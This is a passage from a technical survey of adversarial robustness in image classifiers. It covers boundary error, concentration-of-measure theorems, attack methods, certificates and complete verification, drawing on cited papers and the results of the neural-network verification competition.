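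Even when little of the data lies near the boundary, the boundary may not be where people would put it. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet networks disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four networks used to generate the images matched people's choices about half the time, which was nearly unavoidable because exactly one network of each pair can match any given answer. The result for 17 other robust networks is more informative. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time.

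### Boundary error as a perimeter

Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, rewrite boundary error as a kind of length. They consider two labels, 0 and 1, and let A be the set of inputs that the classifier labels 1. What they call adversarial risk is the robust error used here (with open balls), and they show that

robust error = natural error + ε · Per(A)

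Here Per(A) is the following sum divided by ε:

- the probability that an input has true label 0, lies outside A and is less than ε from A, plus
- the probability that an input has true label 1, lies inside A and is less than ε from the outside.

The sum is the boundary error, split into a strip on each side of the boundary. Dividing it by ε gives a perimeter, as dividing the area of a painted stripe by its width gives its length. The perimeter is weighted, because a stretch of boundary with no data near it adds nothing, and "nonlocal", because it depends on data up to ε away from the boundary.

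The equation holds exactly for every ε and every way of measuring distance. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked inputs, is meant to make the left side small. It therefore amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty for a boundary that runs through data, with ε controlling the size of the penalty.

The earlier example on a line shows the effect of counting boundary error. In its last case, the true label is 0 between 7 and 9, but the classifier gets every input there wrong, and its robust error is 30% at ε = 0.5. Adding boundaries at 7 and 9 would remove 20 points of natural error. It would also create four strips of correctly classified inputs, each 0.5 wide, which add 20 points of boundary error, so the two classifiers tie. At ε = 0.4 the strips add only 16 points, so learning the exception lowers robust error. At ε = 0.6 they add 24 points, so the classifier that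 gets everything between 7 and 9 wrong has the lower robust error.

This is one way robustness can reduce clean accuracy, and robust networks do tend to be less accurate on clean inputs. Bunzel compared the robust networks on RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a related architecture. On CIFAR-10, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.59 points for l∞ and 3.50 points for l2. The comparison can't separate the effect of the perimeter penalty from other causes, such as training being harder.

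Bungert and colleagues also make the problem convex, which removes the risk of getting stuck in a poor local solution. They replace the set A with a function that takes values between 0 and 1, and cutting an optimal function at a threshold gives an optimal set. This result applies when A can be any possible region, but a neural network can form only some of these regions, and ordinary gradient training is not guaranteed to find the best of those.

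On the line, the classifier with its threshold at 5.2 has a boundary error of 8% at ε = 0.5, so its perimeter is 0.08/0.5 = 0.16. Once ε is below 0.2, the perimeter stays at 0.10, because the strip to the left of 5.2 then contains only inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, and only the right-hand strip counts.

More generally, if the boundary and the densities of the two classes are smooth, the l2 perimeter tends to the integral of the data density along the boundary as ε goes to 0. The penalty ε · Per(A) then shrinks in proportion to ε. In l∞, the strip around each flat piece of boundary is thicker by a factor of ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, the ratio of l2 to l∞ distance, so the penalty for that piece is multiplied by the same factor. For CIFAR-10, the penalty in l∞ training is therefore up to 55 times as large for a diagonal piece of boundary as for an axis-aligned piece through equally dense data.

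In real networks, the boundary error is not always proportional to the radius. At 2/255, the ViT-B/2 network of Huang and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 91.74%, so its boundary error is 3.39%. At 8/255, a radius four times as large, the boundary error is 23.10%, almost seven times as large. Data is sparser right beside this network's boundary than a little further out, presumably because training at 8/255 pushed the boundary away from the images. The boundary error of Huang and colleagues' ImageNet ConvNeXt-B is closer to proportional, at 8.82% for 2/255 and 19.88% for 4/255.

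If the data leave a gap around the boundary, the perimeter is zero for any ε smaller than the gap, and requiring robustness at that radius does not increase the error. A finite data set always leaves some gap unless one of its points lies on the boundary, so the important question is whether the distribution behind the data also leaves one.

### Why errors are close to everything in Gaussian data

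For some distributions, even a tiny error region is close to almost all of the data. The argument for this uses the error region enlarged by ε, which contains every input within distance ε of a misclassified one.

Take inputs with n coordinates, each an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, and measure changes in l2. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs. How many inputs lie close to a mistake depends on the shape of the error region, so consider the shape most favourable to the defender. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, take as their starting point, identifies it as a half-space, everything on one side of a hyperplane. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, then an error region of probability p, enlarged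 by ε, has probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε)

and a half-space attains this minimum. A half-space with 1% of the data starts 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, because Φ(−2.33) is about 0.01. Enlarging it moves its edge towards the centre, where the data are denser.

| Enlarged by | Share of inputs covered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2.33 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4.65 | 99% |

If the 1% has any other shape, enlarging it by 2.33 covers at least 50% of the inputs. For example, if it consists of two half-spaces at opposite ends, with 0.5% each, the enlargement covers 80%.

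These distances are small compared with the inputs. The typical length of an input is about √n, which is 55 for the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, so half of all inputs are within 2.33 of a mistake, or about 4% of their length. The 2.33 does not depend on the number of dimensions, but the typical length grows with it, so the problem gets worse as inputs get bigger. If the half-space faces a diagonal direction, the attacker needs to shift each coordinate by only 0.04 standard deviations, because the shifts add up over thousands of coordinates.

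### The general theorem

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, prove a version that does not require Gaussian data. Their version uses a concentration function α(b), the largest share of the data that can lie farther than b from a set holding at least half of the probability. For the Gaussian, α(b) = 1 − Φ(b), which is 16% at b = 1 and 1% at b = 2.33.

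Their theorem has two parts:

1. If natural error is greater than α(b₁), more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of a mistake.
2. If, in addition, α(b₂) is at most γ, then at least 1 − γ of all inputs lie within b₁ + b₂ of a mistake.

To prove the first part, suppose it is false, and let S be the set of inputs more than b₁ from any mistake. S then holds at least half of the probability, so enlarging it by b₁ misses at most α(b₁) of the data. The error region has probability greater than α(b₁), so the enlarged S contains a mistake. Some point of S is therefore within b₁ of a mistake, which contradicts the definition of S. For the second part, the error region enlarged by b₁ holds more than half of the probability, so enlarging it by a further b₂ misses at most α(b₂).

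The theorem holds for every classifier, regardless of training. It assumes a true label for every input and some technical conditions that give enlarged sets a well-defined probability, and it counts an attack as successful only if the classifier is wrong at the new position. The result depends mainly on two assumptions, that natural error is above zero and that α(b) is already small when b is small compared with the inputs.

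Many textbook distributions satisfy the second of these. Mahloujifar and colleagues list the sphere, the cube and any distribution with independent coordinates, where distance is the number of coordinates changed. For the last case, they quote an inequality by Michel Talagrand: if a set has probability p, at most e^(−b²/n)/p of the data is more than b coordinate changes away from it, where n is the number of coordinates. If a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong and n = 3,072, changing up to 128 coordinates is enough to turn half of all inputs into ones it gets wrong. That is again about 4%, although here the attacker may change each chosen coordinate by any amount.

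The theorem does not apply to a perfect classifier, which has no error region, but much of the data can still lie near such a classifier's boundary. Suppose a classifier gives each of two labels, 0 and 1, to half of the Gaussian data. By the isoperimetric inequality, enlarging the region labelled 1 by a distance of 1 makes it cover at least 84% of the data. So at least 34% of the data have label 0 but lie within a distance of 1 of an input labelled 1. The same holds with the labels swapped, so the boundary mass at ε = 1 is at least 68%. With ten equally common labels, it is at least 89%.

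But crossing a perfect classifier's boundary also changes the correct answer, so this is hardly a vulnerability. The calculation rules out a task that combines Gaussian inputs, equally common labels and well-separated true classes.

### Data that leave room between the classes

The standard reply is that real data are not spread out like a Gaussian. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) turn this into two theorems in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. The "data concentration" in their title differs from the concentration that Mahloujifar and co-workers describe. Mahloujifar and co-workers call a distribution concentrated if every set with half of the probability is close to nearly everything, which is bad for robustness. Pal and colleagues call it concentrated if nearly all of the probability sits in a tiny part of the space, which can be good for robustness.

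One of the theorems shows that a classifier can have robust error of at most δ at l2 radius ε only if at least one class has a share 1 − δ of its data in a set of volume at most C·e^(−nε), where C is the volume of that class's label region. This is because robustly classified inputs of a class must lie at least ε inside its label region, and in high dimensions nearly all of a region's volume is near its surface. For example, removing a layer 0.01 thick from a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves less than a ten-trillionth of its volume.

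Small volume alone is not sufficient, since two classes could occupy the same small set, so the other theorem also requires separation. If each class has a set that holds all but a fraction δ of its data, and at most a fraction γ of its data lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets, then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. This classifier enlarges each class's set by ε and gives every point inside that class's label, with a rule for points where the enlarged sets overlap. When the original sets are more than 2ε apart, there are no overlaps and γ is zero.

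An example on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere shows how this fits with the impossibility results. Pal and colleagues place class 1 around a point P, with its distances from P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 is uniform over the rest of the sphere. If the boundary is at distance 0.11 from P, a change of 0.01 takes no class 1 input across it. In high dimensions, practically no class 2 data lie that close to P, so both natural and robust error are almost zero.

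The theorem of Mahloujifar and co-workers still applies here, because class 2 on its own is spread out in the way the theorem requires. In 3,072 dimensions, a classifier that got 2% of class 2 wrong would leave half of that class within about 0.04 of a mistake, on a sphere of radius 1. The robust classifier avoids this by making practically no mistakes in class 2, and even a few scattered mistakes there would be enough for the theorem's conclusion to hold.

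Pal and colleagues state that their result concerns the existence of a robust classifier. It does not give a general method for finding one, and they note that it does not affect earlier results on how computationally hard it is to do so.

### How concentrated image data are

Several researchers have tried to measure which description fits photographs. They look for the region that holds a given share of the images and grows least when enlarged by ε. If even that region grows a lot, every classifier with that much error is vulnerable; otherwise, concentration does not force vulnerability.

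In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched for such regions. For l∞, they grouped the most densely packed images into clusters, covered the clusters with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. For l2, they used unions of balls. On CIFAR-10, they found a region containing 5.94% of the test images, and expanding it by a radius of 8/255 raised that share to 18.13%. They also matched the region's starting size to the natural error of trained networks and compared its growth with the success of attacks on those networks.

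| Data set and radius | Region found, before and after enlarging | Trained network, natural and robust error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l∞, 0.3 | 1.35% → 8.28% | 1.20% → 10.70% |
| MNIST, l2, 1.5 | 1.08% → 2.12% | 1.00% → 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, l∞, 8/255 | 14.22% → 29.21% | 12.70% → 52.96% |

For MNIST in l∞, the network is already close to the region. In the other two rows, something else causes most of the network's robust error.

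The l2 results on CIFAR-10 differ greatly from what independent Gaussian pixels would give. When Mahloujifar and colleagues enlarged a half-space containing 5.27% of the images by 0.49, its share grew to only 5.93%. If the pixel values were independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 0.25, which is close to their actual spread, its share would have grown to at least 63%. The difference arises because neighbouring pixels are correlated. They tend to be bright or dark together, so the images are spread widely along a few directions, and a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to one of those directions must be enlarged a lot to include many more images. The measured growth matches a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 8 in that direction, some 30 times that of a single pixel.

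Prescott and colleagues built their method on this. They proved a version of the isoperimetric inequality for stretched Gaussians and other norms, then searched only among half-spaces, where a one-line formula gives the exact distance from an image to the region. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the earlier search had found an error region that left about 82% of images out of an attacker's reach, while theirs found one that left more than 93%. An error region with about 5% of the images therefore need not grow to more than 7% when it is expanded to include every image within that distance.

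The best current network, the ViT-L/2 of Wu and colleagues, does much worse than that. Its natural error is 4.24% and its robust error is 25.03%, a growth of about 21 points, while concentration requires at most two. These two growth figures use slightly different definitions of a successful attack, but the definitions agree as long as changes of 8/255 don't alter the true label. Better searches can only widen the gap, because a better search is one that finds a region that grows less.

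A good counterargument from Mahloujifar and colleagues, following work by Alhussein Fawzi and co-workers, is that the Gaussian result might also apply to images. If a smooth function turns Gaussian noise into realistic images, a small change to the noise makes a small change to the image, and the result carries over. How much this matters depends on the generator. The one that Reznik and colleagues used takes a vector of 128 noise values with a typical length of about 11.3, so a change of 2.33 is about a fifth of the length rather than 4%, and may alter the image a lot. Prescott and colleagues also object that such estimates describe the generated images, which may differ from real ones.

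On balance, the measurements support the reply more than the claim that vulnerability is inevitable, at least for these data sets and radii. They agree with the class distances that Yang and colleagues measured, which are large enough for a boundary to stay further than 8/255 from every image in the data set. But nobody has built a classifier that errs throughout one of these slow-growing half-spaces and nowhere else, and a learning algorithm may not be able to find one.

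Current methods have not clearly reached the lowest possible boundary error. When Wu and colleagues trained the same ViT-L/2 for 10,000 passes through the data instead of 2,000, its boundary error fell from 22.58% to 20.79% and its robust accuracy rose from 72.17% to 74.97%.

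## Testing whether one input lies within the radius

A single differently labelled point within ε of an input x proves that x is in the near-boundary set. To prove that x is outside, one needs an argument that covers every point in the ball around it. The usual procedure therefore uses different tools for the two answers:

1. Run an attack, which is a search for a differently labelled point near x. If it finds one at distance u, the boundary distance is at most u, and x is inside if u ≤ ε.
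2. If the attack finds nothing within ε, compute a certificate, which is a proof that the label is constant within some radius c of x. The boundary distance is then at least c, and x is outside if c ≥ ε.
3. If the certificate is too small, run a complete verifier. Given enough time, this program either proves the label constant within ε or returns a counterexample.

In practice the verifier has a time limit, so every input ends up marked inside, outside or undecided. A failed attack on its own leaves the input undecided.

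### One input, step by step

This example uses the toy classifier with score max(0, a) + max(0, b) − 1 and l2 distance. At the input x = (0.6, −0.1), only the first unit is on, so the score is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4.

An attack that follows the slope of the score increases a and leaves b unchanged. It finds a label change just past (1, −0.1), so the boundary distance is at most 0.4. A certificate can be computed from the score's steepest slope, which is √2 and occurs where both units are on. Raising the score from −0.4 to 0 therefore takes a move of at least 0.4/√2, or about 0.283.

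These two numbers bracket the boundary distance. The input is outside the set at ε = 0.25 and inside it at ε = 0.45, but undecided at ε = 0.35. One call to a complete verifier at radius 0.35 would settle that case. Further calls can find the distance itself by bisection. Each call tests the midpoint of the bracket and rules out half of it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) mentions bisection as a way to turn a complete verifier into a source of certificates.

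| Call | Radius tested | Verifier's answer | New bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.341 | Label constant | 0.341 to 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.371 | Counterexample | 0.341 to 0.371 |
| 3 | 0.356 | Counterexample | 0.341 to 0.356 |
| 4 | 0.349 | Label constant | 0.349 to 0.356 |

The true distance is 0.354. The nearest boundary point is (0.85, 0.15), on the piece where a + b = 1, and the attack missed it because it went to the piece where a = 1.

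### Why random noise is no test

If adding random noise to x changes its label within ε, x is inside the set. If the label stays the same over many tries, we have learned almost nothing about whether x is inside, at least in high dimensions.

Suppose the boundary near a CIFAR-10 image is a plane at distance ε/2, and we take a step of length ε in a random direction. The step crosses the plane only if its component towards the plane is at least ε/2. In 3,072 dimensions, a random step's component in any given direction is typically about ε/√3072, or ε/55, so crossing requires a component 28 times the typical size.

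Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a bound for noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r around x, when the plane is at distance d:

probability of crossing ≤ ½(1 − d²/r²)^(n/2)

With d = r/2 and n = 3,072, this bound is ½ × 0.75¹⁵³⁶, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹³. If every step has length exactly r, the exponent becomes (n − 2)/2 and the bound is still below 10⁻¹⁹². An attack that moves directly toward the plane reaches it with a step of length r/2.

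Sutton and colleagues also tested real networks. They first ran a gradient-based attack on each image. Where it succeeded, they tried 2,000 random perturbations with l2 lengths of up to 2, 5 or 10 times that of the attack. The last three columns below give the share of these images for which at least one random perturbation changed the label. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

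| Test images | Accuracy | Attack succeeds | Noise up to 2× | Noise up to 5× | Noise up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pairs of classes | 95.80% | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pairs of classes | 99.4% | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs, pairs of classes | 98.51% | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
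| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.52% | 97.07% | – | – | 1.4% |

Someone who tested the ImageNet networks with noise ten times as large as the attack would have declared nearly all the attackable images safe.

The single-plane model is only a rough guide to these numbers. For noise at ten times the plane's distance, it predicts a label change for almost none of the CIFAR-10 images but nearly all of the Fashion-MNIST images, which have only 784 dimensions. In the experiment, the label changed for about half the images in each dataset. Real boundaries bend, and the attack's length may overstate the true distance to the boundary.

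Training on noisy images is not much use as a defence either. When the same researchers added large random perturbations to the CIFAR-10 training images, the networks became much less accurate but barely less vulnerable to attack.

### Searching for the nearest label change

*AttackBench* (2024) divides gradient-based attacks into two families. Fixed-budget attacks look for any label change within a given ε, which is enough for a yes at that radius. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest change that alters the label, so their result applies to every ε at once. They try to solve

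minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

This is hard because the set of permitted δ has an irregular shape and the search can settle in a local minimum. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the main approaches:

- Penalty methods replace the constraint with a cost. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's version minimises c‖δ‖ plus the amount by which the original label's score still exceeds the best other score. The search has to run again for many values of c, which makes it slow.
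- Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN) keeps δ on a sphere around x and moves it along the gradient. It shrinks the sphere when the label has changed and enlarges it when it hasn't.
- DeepFool treats the network as affine at the current point. It uses the formula for the distance to a hyperplane to find the nearest predicted boundary and steps there, then repeats from the new point. It usually needs about three steps.

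DeepFool stops as soon as it reaches another label's region, so it may not find the nearest boundary point. In the toy example, the second unit is off at (0.6, −0.1), so the affine approximation there does not depend on b. DeepFool steps to the boundary piece a = 1 at distance 0.4 and stops, although the other piece is only 0.354 away. At ε = 0.37, someone who relied on this attack would wrongly place the input outside the set.

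In the same paper, Brau and colleagues prove a limit on this error when x lies within a certain distance σ of the boundary. Their method searches for a boundary crossing along the gradient at x, and for such inputs the ratio between the distance it finds and the true distance has a known bound. Because σ depends on the network's first and second derivatives, the theory suits smooth networks better than ReLU networks, whose gradient jumps where a unit switches on. The researchers also had to estimate σ experimentally, so any guarantee that uses the estimate depends on its accuracy.

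According to *AttackBench*, published comparisons of attacks usually report success rates at one ε or the median size of the change found. These figures can rank attacks against each other, but they don't show how far the best attack's result is from the true minimum. Running several different attacks from several starting points and keeping the smallest change lowers the upper bound on that minimum, but only a certificate or a complete verifier can show that the bound is close to it.

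### Certificates from bounded sensitivity

The certificate in the toy example divided the score by its steepest slope, and the same idea works with many labels. Suppose that moving the input by a distance t changes the vector of scores by at most L·t in l2 norm. L is a Lipschitz constant, a bound on the network's sensitivity. Let m be the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores.

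If the score vector changes by a length s, the most efficient way to close the gap is to lower the top score by s/√2 and raise the runner-up by s/√2, which closes it by √2·s in total. The label therefore cannot change while √2·L·t is less than m, so

certified radius = m / (√2·L)

When inputs and scores are both measured in l∞, the factor √2 becomes 2, because each of the two scores can change by the full amount. When both are measured in l1, the factor becomes 1. With a single score F, whose sign gives the label, the certified radius is |F(x)|/L.

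Computing the margin takes one run of the network, so the difficulty is finding a good L. An easy upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. In l2, this constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix for an affine layer, and 1 for a ReLU. The product is usually far too large, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. If the bound is too large by a factor of two at each of ten layers, the certified radius is about a thousand times too small.

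Brau and colleagues therefore recommend building the bound into the network. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and training can then focus on producing large margins. Computing a certificate takes one pass through the trained network. The certificate shows only that the label is stable, so a confidently wrong prediction can still receive a large certified radius.

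A signed distance classifier has a score that is meant to equal the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Almost everywhere, the true l2 distance function changes by exactly 1 per unit of distance in its steepest direction. A score that never changes faster than this is at most the true distance, and is smaller wherever it rises too slowly on the way from the boundary. Dividing the toy score by √2 gives such a score. It equals the true distance at an input such as (0.3, 0.3), where both units are on, but at (0.6, −0.1) it is 0.283, while the true distance is 0.354.

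If a network achieved the ideal slope everywhere that matters, comparing the score with ε would be enough, without an attack or verifier. But a smooth score with the right slope around the boundary is guaranteed to match the distance only near the boundary. And if training encourages the right slope without enforcing an upper limit, the score may exceed the true distance, in which case it can't be used as a certificate.

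Random noise can also produce certificates, but for a smoothed version of the classifier. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and outputs the label that the original classifier returns most often. If that label has probability p > ½ under the noise, the smoothed classifier's label is constant within l2 distance σΦ⁻¹(p) of the input, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. On a CIFAR-10 image, this noise has a typical length of about 14 (0.25 × 55), so it regularly crosses boundaries that steps of length 0.5 would miss.

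The original network may have a boundary much closer to x, so the certificate is useful only if the smoothed classifier is the one deployed. The certificate is also probabilistic, because p is estimated from a finite sample.

### Complete verification

A ReLU network is affine once we know which units are on, and complete verifiers use this to split the problem into simpler cases. For example, in the second call in the bisection table, at radius 0.371, a stays between 0.229 and 0.971, so the first unit is always on. But b can be anywhere from −0.471 to 0.271, so the second unit can be on or off, and the verifier checks each case separately.

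- If the second unit is off, the score is a − 1, which is at most −0.029. The label doesn't change.
- If it is on, the score is a + b − 1. This formula gives −0.5 at x and can rise by up to √2 × 0.371 = 0.524 within the ball, to a maximum of 0.024. The maximum is at (0.862, 0.162), where the second unit really is on, so this point is a counterexample.

At radius 0.341, the same two cases give maximum scores of −0.059 and −0.017. Both are negative, which proves that the label is constant.

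If k units can switch within the ball, there may be 2ᵏ cases. Modern verifiers use branch and bound to avoid checking most of them individually. They quickly compute a bound on the score for a group of cases at once and discard the group if the bound rules out a label change. Otherwise, they fix the state of one more unit and try again.

No known method avoids exponential growth in running time on every network. Guy Katz and co-workers proved that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so it belongs to a large class of problems with no known algorithm that is fast in all cases. Verification is this hard because a ReLU network can encode a logical formula. Let inputs p, q and r be 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression 1 − max(0, 1 − p − (1 − q) − r) is then 1 if "p or not q or r" is true and 0 if it is false. If a network has one such unit for each clause of a long formula,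 and extra units to reject inputs between 0 and 1, its output can change only if some assignment makes every clause true. A fast complete verifier could therefore solve all such formulas quickly.

This is a worst-case statement. In the annual competition for these programs, four entrants solved every problem in a set of 100 formulas encoded this way, with up to 100 variables, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

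The competition's results are the best available evidence of which networks current tools can handle. The 2026 event had 24 regular sets of problems with 3,373 cases in total. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), and the runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. The table gives results for some of the sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Cases solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
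| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 89% |
| Small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100% (next best 61.5%) |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% |

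The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but its set has only 18 cases, and in some of them only one pixel may change. When few units can switch, there are few combinations of unit states to check, even in a huge network. The vision transformers are tiny and their radius is only 1/255, but their attention layers are not piecewise linear and are harder to bound.

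The 100% for the transformers may be unreliable. It belongs to a tool called ACT, which solved all 200 cases, while the overall winner solved 123. The organisers treat a claim that the label is constant as correct unless another tool produces a counterexample. The people who proposed this set had already removed nearly all images with counterexamples, and they acknowledge that the set may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT had ten incorrect results on other sets.

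α,β-CROWN also won the previous year's competition, which had 16 regular sets and the same choice of hardware (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Progress on image classifiers has been gradual. No tool has yet completely solved the CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet sets, which date from 2022. The people who proposed these sets left out images that could be certified with little computation, so the percentages understate performance on ordinary images.

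An experiment on full test sets gives a better idea of how many inputs remain undecided. One of the organisers ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, all trained to be easy to certify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Between 1.3% and 14.3% of the images remained undecided, depending on the network. For the worst case, a CIFAR-10 network with l∞ radius 2/255, the images divide as follows:

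| Result | Share of test images |
|---|---|
| Classified correctly, label proved constant | 60.3% |
| Classified correctly, counterexample found | 10.8% |
| Classified correctly, undecided | 14.3% |
| Classified incorrectly | 14.6% |

Even after a long and computationally intensive test, this network's boundary error is only known to be between 10.8% and 25.1%. The most robust networks on current leaderboards are much larger and were not trained for certification. For most of their images, an attack can show that the input is inside the set, but no existing method can show that it is outside.

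Verifiers can also find counterexamples that attacks miss. In another set of 60 problems, the networks have counterexamples that the designers hid from standard attacks. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, while SuperSimple, an entrant that combines simple existing techniques, found none.

The verifiers are software and may contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. The proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers when they run the network, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may get different labels on different machines. Inputs whose boundary distance is almost exactly ε may therefore have no answer that holds on every machine. The 2026 rules specify a reference program for checking counterexamples, which makes the competition's results reproducible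 but doesn't determine which label is correct.

### Counting candidates for the nearest point

For some networks without ReLU units, algebra can give the exact distance to the boundary. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) studies networks whose units output a power zᵈ instead of max(0, z). The scores are then polynomials in the inputs, so the points where two scores tie form a curve or surface defined by a polynomial equation.

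If p is the nearest point of a smooth surface to x in l2, the line from x to p meets the surface at a right angle. Other points can also have this property. For example, four lines from a point near the centre of an ellipse meet the ellipse at right angles, and only the shortest gives the distance. The right-angle condition and the equation of the surface form a system of polynomial equations whose solutions are the candidates for p.

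The Euclidean distance degree, or ED degree, is the number of solutions for a typical x, including those with complex coordinates. For a network with one hidden layer and typical weights, it is

d(1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)² + … + (d − 1)ᵐ⁻¹)

where m is the number of inputs or the number of hidden units, whichever is smaller. With m = 10, there are 20 candidates at degree 2. At degree 3 there are 3 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 3,069, and at degree 4 there are 118,096. For CIFAR-10 images and a hidden layer of at least 3,072 units, the count is 6,144 at degree 2 but about 10⁹²⁵ at degree 3.

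Alexandr and colleagues find the candidates with homotopy continuation. This method starts from a system of equations with known solutions and tracks every solution as it gradually changes the system into the required one. The distance from the input to the nearest real solution is its distance to the surface. Repeating this for each competing label and taking the smallest result gives the boundary distance itself, rather than lower and upper bounds on it.

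The method spends most of its computation on complex solutions, which don't correspond to possible inputs. It has to track them because there is no way to tell in advance which solutions will be real. For very wide random networks with n inputs, the expected number of real solutions grows with the degree d no faster than dⁿᐟ², compared with dⁿ for all solutions. The method is therefore practical only when the ED degree is small, as with few inputs, a narrow hidden layer or quadratic units.

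### Refusing inputs at run time

A deployed system has only the input it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. Refusing every near-boundary input guards against such changes, but it also refuses many unaltered inputs.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows that a refusal radius of ε/2 is enough to protect the inputs that the system would normally accept. This follows from the earlier result that, when a move of at most ε changes the label, at least one of the two inputs is within ε/2 of the boundary. If the original input is further away than that, the altered one must be within ε/2, so the system refuses it.

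Refusing inputs this way lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs to the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. For the 2026 ViT-B/2 network with a refusal radius of 2/255, accuracy would fall from 95.13% to at most 91.74%. On the images it still classifies correctly, the system would then never accept a wrong label after a change of up to 4/255. This assumes an exact test for every input, which nobody can run on a network of that size.

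Tramèr also proves the converse. Suppose a detector, meaning a classifier that may refuse, handles an input x robustly at radius ε. It labels x correctly, and it either refuses or correctly labels everything within ε of x. One can then build a classifier that never refuses and is robust at x up to ε/2:

1. Given an altered input x̂ within ε/2 of x, output the detector's label if it accepts x̂.
2. If it refuses, search within ε/2 of x̂ for any input that it accepts, and output the label of that one.

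The search must succeed, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any point it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's label for that point is correct. The resulting classifier is inefficient, since the search can be as hard as verification, but it needs no more training data than the detector.

So, ignoring computation and a factor of two in the radius, detecting altered inputs is no easier than classifying them correctly. Tramèr used this result to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed, although none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Later attacks completely broke many of these defences.

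The system needs a rule for undecided inputs. If it refuses an input only when an attack finds a label change, it accepts all undecided inputs and has no guarantee. Accepting an input only when a certificate covers ε/2 preserves the guarantee, but the system then also refuses some inputs that are far enough from the boundary. A network with a built-in Lipschitz bound can make this check in a single pass, whereas complete verification is usually too slow.

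Randomized smoothing falls in between, because it works with almost any network but may need 100,000 passes per input. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network to predict the result of the noisy vote in one pass. They then subtract from its prediction a safety allowance calculated from a separate sample of inputs. The share of test images that their method both classified correctly and certified was within 0.84 percentage points of the share achieved with up to 10,000 noisy passes per image.

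Their guarantee holds with high probability for new inputs from the same distribution as that sample. An attacker's inputs need not come from that distribution, and an attacker could search for inputs on which the second network overestimates the radius. The method is therefore suitable for measuring how stable ordinary inputs are, but a system that uses it to decide which inputs to refuse would have no guarantee against the attacks it is meant to stop.

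## Estimating the size of the near-boundary set by sampling

An attack or a verifier tests one input at a time. Running such a test on many random points gives an estimate of how much of a region lies in the near-boundary set. Burfitt and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Choose a region of input space, the domain, and draw points from it uniformly at random.
2. Attack each point.
3. Count the points whose label changes within ε, and divide by the number drawn.

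The result estimates the share of the domain's volume within ε of the boundary. If the points come from the data distribution instead, for example from a test set, the same count estimates boundary mass.

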